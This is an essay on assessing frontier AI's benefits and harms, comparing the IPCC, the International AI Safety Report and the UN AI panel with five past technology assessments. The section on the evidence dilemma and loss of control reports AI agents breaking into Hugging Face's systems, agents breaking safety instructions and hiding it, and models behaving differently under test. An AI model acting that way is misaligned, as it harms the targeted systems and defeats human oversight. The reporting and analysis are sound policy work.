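A national panel leaves out most of the people whom frontier AI affects, but public discussions can be held in many countries at once. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed global warming in the same format, and ambassadors from five countries later met in the Danish parliament to discuss the results. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They argued that rival states would not trust evaluators engaged by the companies.

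A global assembly takes a long time to organise, so Landemore suggested starting with a consultation through the AI chatbots that more than a billion people already use. The consultation could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI within months, which people could then correct in slower meetings. But people without access to a chatbot would have no say in the draft, and companies with a large stake in the answer would control the models that summarised everyone's views. Landemore acknowledged both problems and cited an investigation that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. An independent team could at least check the summaries against a random sample of the original answers.

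Nobody can consult future generations, but organisers could ask a panel for two verdicts, one counting only people alive today and one giving later generations equal weight. The two verdicts could differ greatly, as Bostrom's calculations did with and without future generations.

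## Summarising the science and leaving the weighing to governments

Citizens' panels, legislatures and economists all need to know how large and how likely a harm is in order to weigh it. If each group consults its own experts, they can disagree without knowing whether they differ over facts or values. In the earlier release example, two governments that thought the harm equally bad would still choose differently if one put the chance of an unsafe model at 1% and the other at 8%. Supporters of international scientific panels want scientists to agree on that probability first, or at least explain why they can't, so that governments can then argue about values.

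They want the scientists to be independent, because officials with a stake in the outcome could slant the evidence. They also want scientists from many countries, because companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models, and other governments have reason to distrust an account written only in Washington or Beijing. Most of those governments lack the technical staff to write their own. If the summary leaves out the verdict, countries that disagree about how much risk to accept can still endorse it, much as members of Congress with opposed interests could accept the same OTA study.

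### How the climate panel prepares a report

The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments. It recruits scientists to assess published research. For the fifth assessment's volume on physical science, Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 contributing authors. Work began in March 2009, and the summary was due in September 2013.

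According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), a report's authors first write a draft that any interested expert can review. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft and on an early version of the summary for policymakers. Governments comment again on the summary's final draft. The authors reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and review editors check that the authors have properly considered the substantive ones. The sixth assessment drew 206,478 comments. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished reports, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected.

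Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they all agree. When delegates dispute a passage, the chairs can propose a "huddle", an informal discussion with the authors, as one author recounted in ECO Magazine. Katharine Mach, who led a study of the process, said in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the sessions take a week and often run through the night towards the end. The authors are there to make sure that every change is scientifically sound and consistent with the full report. Governments "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without editing it line by line, according to another IPCC fact sheet (2024), so a reader who suspects that diplomats have softened the summary can check it against the chapters.

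### Fixed words for confidence and probability

IPCC authors use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. One of them, confidence, expresses how sure the authors are that a finding is valid, in five steps from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the level of agreement, which can be low, medium or high. If many good trials all found that chatbots speed up routine programming, a panel could state that finding with high confidence. If it had only a few trials with conflicting results, it would report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no confidence level.

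Likelihood expresses a probability, which authors can base on statistics, models or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors should use these terms only when they have high or very high confidence in the probability, and should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. People can later compare a stated probability with events, as researchers have done with climate projections, which they cannot do with a statement that something "may" happen.

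These bands are too wide for some decisions about AI. For example, Jones's calculations justified heavy spending on safety at a 1% chance of extinction and none at 0.1%, yet both chances count as "exceptionally unlikely". A panel on AI would need to give numerical ranges where the evidence allows and report on improbable outcomes that would be severe or irreversible, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advised.

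The guidance also covers effects that could turn out positive or negative and that researchers cannot measure well. The net benefit of frontier AI currently fits that description. In such cases, authors should assign no confidence level, describe the evidence and agreement, and explain the conditions under which the effect would be positive or negative. A scientific panel following the IPCC's rules could therefore report a good deal about net benefit without concluding whether frontier AI is net beneficial.

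Even good rules can be hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) noted that the IPCC had not updated the system since 2010, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. Groups also tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down their own estimate before discussion begins.

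### Two panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers general-purpose AI and the "emerging risks" at the frontier of its capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second leaves them out, partly to complement a new United Nations panel.

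More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report and had full discretion over its content. They received comments from government nominees, senior researchers, campaign groups and AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The report's procedures, described in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Contributors should seek consensus, but the report can record dissenting views. For example, the executive summary explains that some economists expect new work to make up for job losses while others expect much lower employment and wages, and it does not choose between the two views.

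The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so Bengio helps lead both efforts.

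The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, four months after the panel first met. It covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
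- management, governance and reliability.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Agreement among contributors | They differ on some points | "Broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point |
| Governments' part | Nominees from over 30 countries and organisations advise | The General Assembly appoints the members, but no government approves the text |
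| Net judgement | None in the executive summary | None |
| Scale for confidence | None in the executive summary or introduction | None |

The UN panel comes closest to a verdict when it calls the benefits of general-purpose AI "real but conditional on policy and institutional choices". It adds that the harms fall on specific populations and grow with careless use. According to Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the panel views AI as "neither inherently good nor bad", which is compatible with any net result.

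Without a scale, readers cannot tell how seriously to take some of the warnings. The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The panel does have what amounts to a two-step scale, because it lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on employment and on economy-wide productivity. Bengio and colleagues went further on future AI capabilities by including expert forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

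### The evidence for benefits

The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report has one paragraph on benefits. It mentions useful applications in healthcare, research and education, and argues that people must manage the risks to realise AI's full potential. That is reasonable for a report about risks, but it gives a government little to weigh against those risks.

The UN panel gave much more evidence. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from blindness. The patients benefited because an existing care network could treat them. In science, more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, though the number of users does not measure how many treatments have resulted.

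Much of this evidence concerns systems built for one task. The panel credits "purpose-built, task-specific AI" with the measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture, but most of its warnings about deception, loss of control and misuse concern general-purpose models. A reader who subtracted the harms from the gains would be comparing two different technologies. A health ministry could use a narrow eye-screening system without a frontier model, so the sight it saves is not a benefit of frontier AI.

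Two of the panel's examples are more relevant. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved their results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version designed to give hints improved them by 127%. In a later test, students who had used the standard chatbot did worse than those who had not used AI, a problem that the version with hints reduced. Researchers who measured only the practice results would have mistaken the standard chatbot's harm for a benefit. In the other example, Mozilla developers using advanced models fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This is a clear gain over a known baseline, although attackers could use the same ability to find flaws.

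The panel could offer only a wide range of forecasts for the whole economy. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect it to raise national output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold but wages fall sharply.

Some of the benefits also look larger in one part of the report than in another. The executive summary credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but the body describes a tenfold increase in the flow of data, which need not bring discoveries ten times sooner. In a forecast for the United States in 2030, the main text presents 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes the same figure as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. If the footnote is right, some of that growth would happen without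 AI and should not count as a benefit. Reviewers with more time might have caught these inconsistencies.

### When clear evidence comes too late

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt rules that fail or do harm, while those that wait may find it is too late to act. Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but he stressed how societies come to depend on a technology, while the panels emphasise that AI changes faster than researchers can study it. The UN panel adds that developers hold much of the evidence, and that models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it.

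A panel that summarises published research adds its own delay. The IPCC's volume on physical science took four and a half years. An AI report that took that long would describe outdated systems. During that time, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can handle would have grown about 200-fold, even at the slowest rate the UN panel cites, a doubling every seven months.

One solution is to publish shorter reports more often. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which introduced the first update to the 2025 safety report, Bengio, Clare and Carina Prunkl acknowledged that a single annual report could not keep up. That update appeared in October 2025, and a second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November (PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

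The UN panel faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported further details in August. On 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the break-in, the panel published its first thematic brief, on what the incident meant for human control of AI.

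*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's press release, gave two main lessons. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not improving as fast as AI's capabilities. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

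So a panel can work in weeks, at least on a single event that others have already investigated. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and had no time for anything like the IPCC's review. Speed is less of a problem if the panel says what it has not yet checked and corrects the text later. A government deciding that autumn whether to restrict AI agents would have found an imperfect brief more useful than a polished one in 2030.

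The brief also shows why a panel needs fixed terms. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control" scenarios. By September, Bengio was saying that the three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system. Both the evidence and the definition had changed. The February report defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while the brief defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An incident that people eventually stopped could meet the brief's definition but not the earlier one.

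### How much influence governments have

The IPCC gives governments a veto over each line of its summary. This makes the summary hard to disown, since a minister who rejects a finding must explain why the same government approved it. But a delegate may still get a true statement removed or made vaguer, even if they cannot insert a false one, and people who read only the summary would not notice.

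The AI panels gave up that commitment for speed and freedom. The UN does not review or approve its panel's findings, and Bengio's writing team could reject any nominee's comments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said of the panel's report, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News' *'The science is here'*). But no government signed the report, so any government can still dispute it. The countries named as contributing advisers to the 2026 safety report include China but not the United States, where several leading developers are based.

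Governments can influence a panel without editing its text. Britain commissioned the safety report, and its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. In a foreword, the minister Narayan hoped the work would help "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund support the UN panel. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, but a panel that depends on a few funders has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Multi-year funding from more countries would reduce that pressure.

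This approach also depends on governments doing the weighing. In July the UN panel presented its report in Geneva to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to regulate. Climate negotiators can use the IPCC's findings when they bargain over commitments under a treaty, but no comparable treaty obliges governments to decide what to do about the UN panel's findings on AI.

### The weighing in what gets included

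A panel that declines to weigh benefits against harms still decides which ones to describe. Because the International AI Safety Report is about safety, it looks mostly like a list of dangers, even if each entry is accurate. The UN panel covers both opportunities and risks, but it chose to focus on "some of the most pressing", which requires a view of what matters. The General Assembly also excluded military uses, and a reader could not judge the net effect of AI on the world from a report that omits its effects on war.

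A panel's standard of proof matters as much as its list of topics. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Bengio urged researchers to avoid any statement that might turn out to be wrong, especially when governments could act on it. Applied strictly, this rule would protect a panel from raising false alarms, but it would also exclude harms and benefits that nobody has yet proved. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors about this trade-off, and their scales let authors include an uncertain claim and say how uncertain it is.

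The UN panel's report also makes recommendations, although its mandate is to be "non-prescriptive". One passage states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". That depends on how much the incentives would cost and how much safety they would bring, and the passage gives no estimate of either. OTA's auditors found similar unsupported preferences in reports that many staff thought could not make recommendations.

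The panel's leaders have been more open about their own conclusions. At the launch, Ressa said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", a judgement that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Two days after the September brief, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described uncontrolled AI as "an unprecedented threat". Scientists who believe this have good reason to say so, and the public is better off knowing what a panel's leaders think. But people may mistake a co-chair's judgement for the panel's, and those who disagree with it may come to distrust the evidence. Electing co-chairs who disagree about the balance of benefits and harms would make that less likely.

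Fast briefs could tilt the evidence further towards harms. An accident calls for a response, while many benefits build up slowly, with no single event to prompt a review. If the panel wrote briefs mainly in response to incidents, governments would get more recent evidence on harms than on benefits. The panel plans briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the use of AI in different sectors. It could also schedule regular briefs on benefits, and the first could examine whether the patients in India kept their sight.

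## Five past verdicts compared with what happened

Following up the patients in India would test one recent claim about AI. Some assessments of earlier technologies are forty or fifty years old, so we can test them against much more evidence.

A past verdict can be right about which effects occur, how large they are, or whether the benefits outweigh the harms. For the imaginary drug-discovery system, the assessors predicted 50,000 extra years of healthy life, worth $5 billion, and job losses valued at $3 billion. If patients gain only 35,000 years, the assessors overestimated the benefit by more than 40%, but they were right about the balance, because the benefit is still worth $3.5 billion. If patients gain only 25,000 years, the benefit is worth $2.5 billion and the harms outweigh it, even though the assessors correctly predicted both the new medicines and the lay-offs.

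A fair test of a past verdict on whether benefits outweighed harms keeps the assessors' own unit, baseline, population, period and rule for combining the two. Otherwise, someone who values a healthy year at $50,000 instead of the assessors' $100,000 could reject the verdict without finding any mistake in the forecast. Many assessors, including OTA's, gave no such verdict. Later evidence can still show whether their facts were right and whether they were right to withhold a verdict.

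Hindsight can make a test of past verdicts unfair. Once people know that an accident happened, they find the warnings about it obvious and forget similar warnings about accidents that never happened. If assessors give a harm a 10% chance and it happens, they may have badly underestimated it, or this may have been the one time in ten. It is fairer to ask what evidence they had, what more they could have found out, and whether they described the gaps in their evidence.

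Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. Suppose scientists warn that a fleet of aircraft will damage the ozone layer, and the government cancels the aircraft. The warning then looks like a false alarm, even though it was about a fleet that nobody built. Reassurance can backfire in a similar way if officials who trust one safeguard relax the others. Both problems are smaller if people read a forecast as conditional, such as "if 500 aircraft fly, ozone will fall". They can then check the parts that do not depend on the policy, for example by measuring the chemistry in a laboratory or looking at countries that ignored the warning.

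### Lie detectors

In March 1983 President Reagan authorised federal agencies to make employees take polygraph tests during investigations of leaks. The Defense Department also wanted to use the tests to screen people with access to highly classified information. The chairman of a House committee and its senior Republican asked OTA whether the tests worked.

A polygraph usually records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner infers deception from stronger reactions to some questions than to others. OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) assessed only how accurately examiners could tell truth from deception. It left out the tests' usefulness and their effects on privacy, so it did not weigh benefits against harms.

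Six earlier reviews had put average accuracy between 64% and 98%. OTA examined 24 studies and found that examiners correctly identified between about 35% and 100% of guilty people. It declined to give an overall figure because accuracy depended on the examiner, the questions and the purpose of the test. In investigations of specific crimes, the tests detected deception better than chance, but with significant errors. OTA found only four studies relevant to screening employees, all with serious limitations, and concluded that the evidence did not establish that the tests were valid for this purpose.

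It also explained why screening would be a problem even with a very good test. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty, a test that is 99% accurate will probably catch that person, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 who are innocent.

Twenty years later, the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reached much the same conclusions. The council judged that tests about specific incidents could detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening employees was almost certainly less accurate, because the examiner does not know what they might be hiding and has to ask general questions.

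The council expected a screening programme that caught most spies to implicate hundreds or thousands of innocent employees for each spy it caught. OTA's example had only ten innocent employees per spy because it assumed a more accurate test and a higher share of guilty employees. If the test is 90% accurate and one employee in 10,000 is a spy, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every 10,000 tested. Examiners can reduce that number by making the test harder to fail, but then they miss most of the spies.

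The council also weighed the benefits against the harms, which OTA had not done. It found that the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, could not justify relying on polygraphs for screening. Fear of the test might deter spies or prompt confessions, but there was no evidence that a real polygraph did this better than a dummy machine that people believed was real. The council also worried that officials who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions. In 2006 the department began requiring a specific cause before giving an employee a polygraph screening test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

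OTA's conclusions lasted because it asked a narrow question, distinguished between the test's different uses, and reported where evidence was missing. It also helped that the technology and the research on it hardly changed, an advantage few assessors of AI will have. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, found that the quality of research had improved little since 2003 and that the council's conclusions still stood. The agreement between OTA and the council is weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on some of the same studies.

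### Supersonic airliners

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the development of an American supersonic transport, or SST. Supporters expected jobs, exports and faster travel, while opponents objected to the cost, sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Members weighed these arguments against one another in debate and then voted.

The main scientific assessment came after the vote. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can harm people and other living things. *Pollution of the stratosphere* describes an early study that estimated the emissions of 500 SSTs and emphasised the danger to ozone from water vapour. Scientists also worried about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. At Congress's request, the Department of Transportation set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program in autumn 1971. *Report of findings, the effects of stratospheric pollution by aircraft*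 (Grobecker, Coroniti and Cannon, 1974) presented the program's results.

The programme predicted that 100 large SSTs flying at 20 km would reduce total ozone by 1.74%. If the loss grew in proportion to the fleet, 500 aircraft would reduce ozone by nearly 9%. In its own 1975 report, the National Academy of Sciences also expected large fleets to deplete ozone.

By 1978 NASA had repeated the calculation with newer measurements of reaction rates and found that one type of SST flying at the same altitude would instead increase ozone, by 0.03% to 0.12%. It concluded that fleets of a realistic size should cause no concern. In 1999, however, the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* projected that emissions from supersonic aircraft in the stratosphere would decrease ozone. Anyone who checked the 1974 forecast in 1978 would have called it a false alarm, although the 1999 report supported its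 direction.

The calculation was unstable because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone under some conditions and help to form it under others. The total effect is the difference between the two, so new measurements of a few reactions could change the result from a net loss of ozone to a net gain. Readers could not tell this from a single figure such as 1.74%.

Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, all with the two countries' national carriers. They burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and the sonic boom kept them from flying at full speed over most land. The planned American aircraft was larger and faster, so its finances could have been different, but Concorde's record suggests that Congress avoided a commercial failure.

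The 14 Concordes are too few to show how a fleet of 500 would have affected ozone. Johnston, in *The atmospheric effects of stratospheric aircraft*, attributed the absence of a large fleet to both environmental and economic reasons. Congress's decision has held up fairly well, but mostly for economic reasons. Even if the 1978 calculation had been correct, cancelling the aircraft would probably still have been the better choice.

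### Nuclear reactors

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a severe reactor accident was and how many people it could kill. No large commercial reactor had yet had such an accident, so the commission had no past cases from which to estimate the risk. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the results. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that an official named Hanauer supported the project but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

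He had reason to worry. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and its backup fails equally often. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 10,000 coincides with a flood that disables both pumps, the risk of losing both is about 100 times higher. Analysts who leave out the flood will get a precise figure that is far too low, and checking the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

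The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team compared the danger to the public with that from other accidents and natural disasters, and found the nuclear risk much smaller. They did not compare it with the benefits of the electricity or the harms of other power stations. The comparison still sounded like a verdict on nuclear power, and supporters used it as one. The Union of Concerned Scientists responded critically in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977).

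The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but not how Rasmussen's team had presented the results. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that his group had no reason to think the team had set the risk too high or too low, but was sure they had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions". The group also found that outside experts had not reviewed the study properly, and that its executive summary described the full report poorly.

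The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted most of this in January 1979. In its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It also stopped treating the figure for the overall risk of accidents as reliable, in a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International. The electric power industry's research institute disagreed. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the team had most likely overestimated the risk, and could not have underestimated it by a factor of four or more.

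Ten weeks after the commission's statement, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. By then, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5%. At four times that rate, it would have been nearly 10%, and at ten times, about 22%. The accident made the higher rates more believable, but one accident is not enough to choose between them.

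Other parts of the study were more accurate. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had worried regulators most. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let water escape, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The team had also expected most core melts to kill few people or none. The reactor's containment building held back almost all the radioactive material, and later studies found no detectable effect on residents' health.

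So the team was right about which failures deserved attention, but its estimate of the total chance of a core melt was too uncertain to justify the reassurance people drew from it. This is partly because an error that affects every accident estimate in the same way changes the total but not the ranking. Regulators could have used the ranking to improve training and equipment before 1979 without knowing whether the total was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

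### Genetically modified crops

In 2003, the Strategy Unit, a team at the centre of the British government, studied the costs and benefits of GM crops for the economic review that accompanied the "GM Nation?" debate. The environment secretary had commissioned the study (Beckett 2003). The team compared growing GM crops commercially in Britain with not growing them, covering both existing crops and those that might appear over the next 10 to 15 years. Few assessments have had such a clear baseline and period.

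The team made no recommendations and described several scenarios instead of calculating one total. In one scenario, called "tangled threads", the government allowed the crops without properly protecting conventional and organic farmers. According to the campaign site GMWatch, food without GM ingredients became more expensive in this scenario and the policy was unpopular.

The team expected GM crops to bring little economic benefit, at least in the short term, because few existing GM crops suited British conditions and consumers did not want them (4NI, *Report finds GM crops will offer 'limited' economic benefit*). Farmers and food companies would also have to pay to keep GM and other crops apart (*Study questions GM cost benefits*). In the talk *Field Work*, the project's leader, Coates (2003), quoted reactions ranging from "worse than useless" to "careful economic analysis".

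Separate field trials measured the effect on wildlife. Researchers planted part of each field with a crop that could survive a powerful weedkiller and the rest with a conventional variety, then counted weeds and insects. SCRI, a Scottish crop research institute that took part, described the trials as the most comprehensive study anywhere of the habitat in farmed fields.

The results, published in October 2003, differed by crop. The Guardian's *Case not proven* (2003) reported that fields of GM sugar beet had fewer butterflies, bees and weed seeds than conventional ones, and that GM spring oilseed rape also reduced wildlife. GM maize seemed better for wildlife than conventional maize. But farmers were treating conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller the European Union was about to ban, so GM maize was being compared with a farming practice that would soon end.

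British farmers did not grow GM crops commercially in the years that followed, so nobody can check directly how much they would have gained. The best evidence comes from elsewhere. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed two decades of experience with the crops. It found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was riskier to health than other food. Crops that resisted insects had reduced losses where pests were common, but American yields had not risen faster overall since farmers adopted GM varieties. Weeds resistant to the main weedkiller used with the crops had become a serious problem for farmers in many places.

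The yield findings fit the Strategy Unit's modest expectations, although the main GM crops in the Americas, such as soya and cotton, matter little to British farming. The forecast may also have been partly self-fulfilling, if doubts about demand discouraged companies from developing crops for Britain and so kept the benefits small.

Trials that last a few seasons can miss weed resistance. Suppose one weed in a million can survive a weedkiller, and each year of spraying makes such weeds ten times more common. After three years, one weed in 1,000 would survive, which a researcher could easily overlook. After six years, nearly all of them would. The British trials were well suited to measuring the immediate effect of killing more weeds, but they could not show the effect of many years of repeated spraying.

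### Computers at work

In the mid-1980s, OTA published two reports on computers and jobs, one about factories and the other about offices, where about 45% of American workers worked. OTA described possible benefits, such as higher productivity, and possible harms, including job losses, narrower work and weaker privacy. It also set out policy options, but did not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

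OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covered robots and other computer-controlled machines. In the chapter *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, OTA predicted that these machines would reduce factory jobs but would not necessarily cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s. Towns that depended on declining industries might still suffer. OTA added that changes in demand and imports affect employment far more than technology does.

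This forecast did well over the period it covered. American manufacturers employed about 17.8 million people in 1984 and 17.3 million in 2000, while the national unemployment rate fell from 7.5% to 4%. By 2010 factory jobs had dropped to about 11.5 million, but the country had also been through two recessions and a surge in imports from China. The totals cannot show how many of the lost jobs machines replaced.

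OTA made a bolder forecast about office work in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). It expected computers to reduce the labour needed to handle a given amount of information, but it also expected cheaper information to increase demand for it. OTA thought the most likely result was slower growth in office jobs and eventually a fall from a peak in the 1990s, though it called this "by no means certain".

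Other forecasters disagreed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected strong growth in office work, and OTA criticised it for relying too heavily on past staffing patterns. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin expected automation to sharply reduce clerical work's share of employment. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed 30 years of evidence and projected that new technology would not reduce demand for clerical workers.

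Several sources show what happened later. *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* gives figures for typists, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office, administrative support largest occupation* (2001) gives the share of office support work as a whole. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022) covers more recent losses, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) looks at whole sectors, such as finance and professional services.

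| Forecast from the 1980s | Later figure |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: typists' jobs grow by 15% to 19% between 1982 and 1995, from about 970,000 | 241,000 typists and word processors in 2002 |
| Leontief and Duchin: with rapid automation, clerical work falls from 17.8% of jobs in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000 | Office support work was almost 18% of jobs in 2000 |
| OTA: office jobs probably peak in the 1990s and then fall | The main office sectors normally grew outside recessions, until a net fall in the three years to early 2026 |
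| Hunt and Hunt: new technology does not reduce demand for clerical jobs | Over 2 million office support jobs disappeared between 2016 and 2021 |

The occupational categories changed over the years, so only the large differences mean much. Typing jobs shrank by roughly three-quarters, which is consistent with OTA's expectation that machines would read printed text and computers would exchange data directly, so fewer people would have to retype information. But office work as a whole kept growing long after the 1990s. Professional and managerial jobs had been expanding for most of the century. Together with clerical, sales and most service work, they rose from a quarter of American employment in 1910 to three-quarters in 2000 (Wyatt and Hecker, 2006, *Occupational changes during the 20th century*).

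Total office employment was much harder to forecast than the decline of typing, because it depended on which of OTA's two trends was stronger. Suppose the amount of information that offices handle grows by 5% a year. If the labour needed for each unit falls by 4% a year, office employment rises by 13% over 15 years. If it falls by 6% a year, employment drops by 18%. A small error in estimating either trend can reverse the result. OTA acknowledged that deciding which trend was stronger was a judgement call.

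Its advice depended less on the forecast. OTA saw no need for immediate intervention but suggested that Congress improve the government's ability to detect changes in employment early, which would have been useful whether office jobs peaked in 1995 or 2023.

### Which claims lasted

The table compares the five cases by the three tests.

| Assessment | Facts | Size of effects | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
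| Polygraph tests, 1983 | Held for both criminal cases and screening | OTA's example gave far fewer false accusations than the 2003 review expected | OTA gave none |
| Supersonic airliners, 1971–75 | Later models reversed the predicted ozone loss, then restored it | The 1.74% figure did not last | Congress's cancellation looks sound, mainly on economic grounds |
| Reactor accidents, 1975 | Small leaks and human error proved important | The overall risk was far more uncertain than the team reported | None, though people treated a comparison with other risks as one |
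| GM crops in Britain, 2003 | Evidence from abroad fits the modest expectations | Nobody could measure the gains in Britain | Depended on the scenario |
| Computers at work, 1984–85 | Typing declined, and factory automation did not bring mass unemployment | Office work as a whole peaked decades later than OTA expected | OTA gave none |

In these cases, the claims that lasted best were about a particular use or mechanism, such as how screening produces false suspects, which failures endanger a reactor, or which office tasks a computer can take over. Statements that evidence was missing also lasted well. Claims about totals did worse, especially where the total was a small difference between large opposing effects, as it was for ozone and office jobs. A judgement of frontier AI's net benefit would be a claim about a total of this kind.

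Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often assessors are right. All five are well known and well documented, and four are American. Assessors may have made many sound forecasts of totals that nobody remembers, and many poor claims about mechanisms. Estimating that rate would require a much larger set of assessments, selected without regard to how they turned out.

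## How often assessors miss harms, raise false alarms or misjudge costs

Nobody has compiled a set of scored early judgements for technology assessment, but researchers in neighbouring fields have scored dozens at a time. Their results suggest how far a government can rely on such judgements and in which direction the judgements are likely to err.

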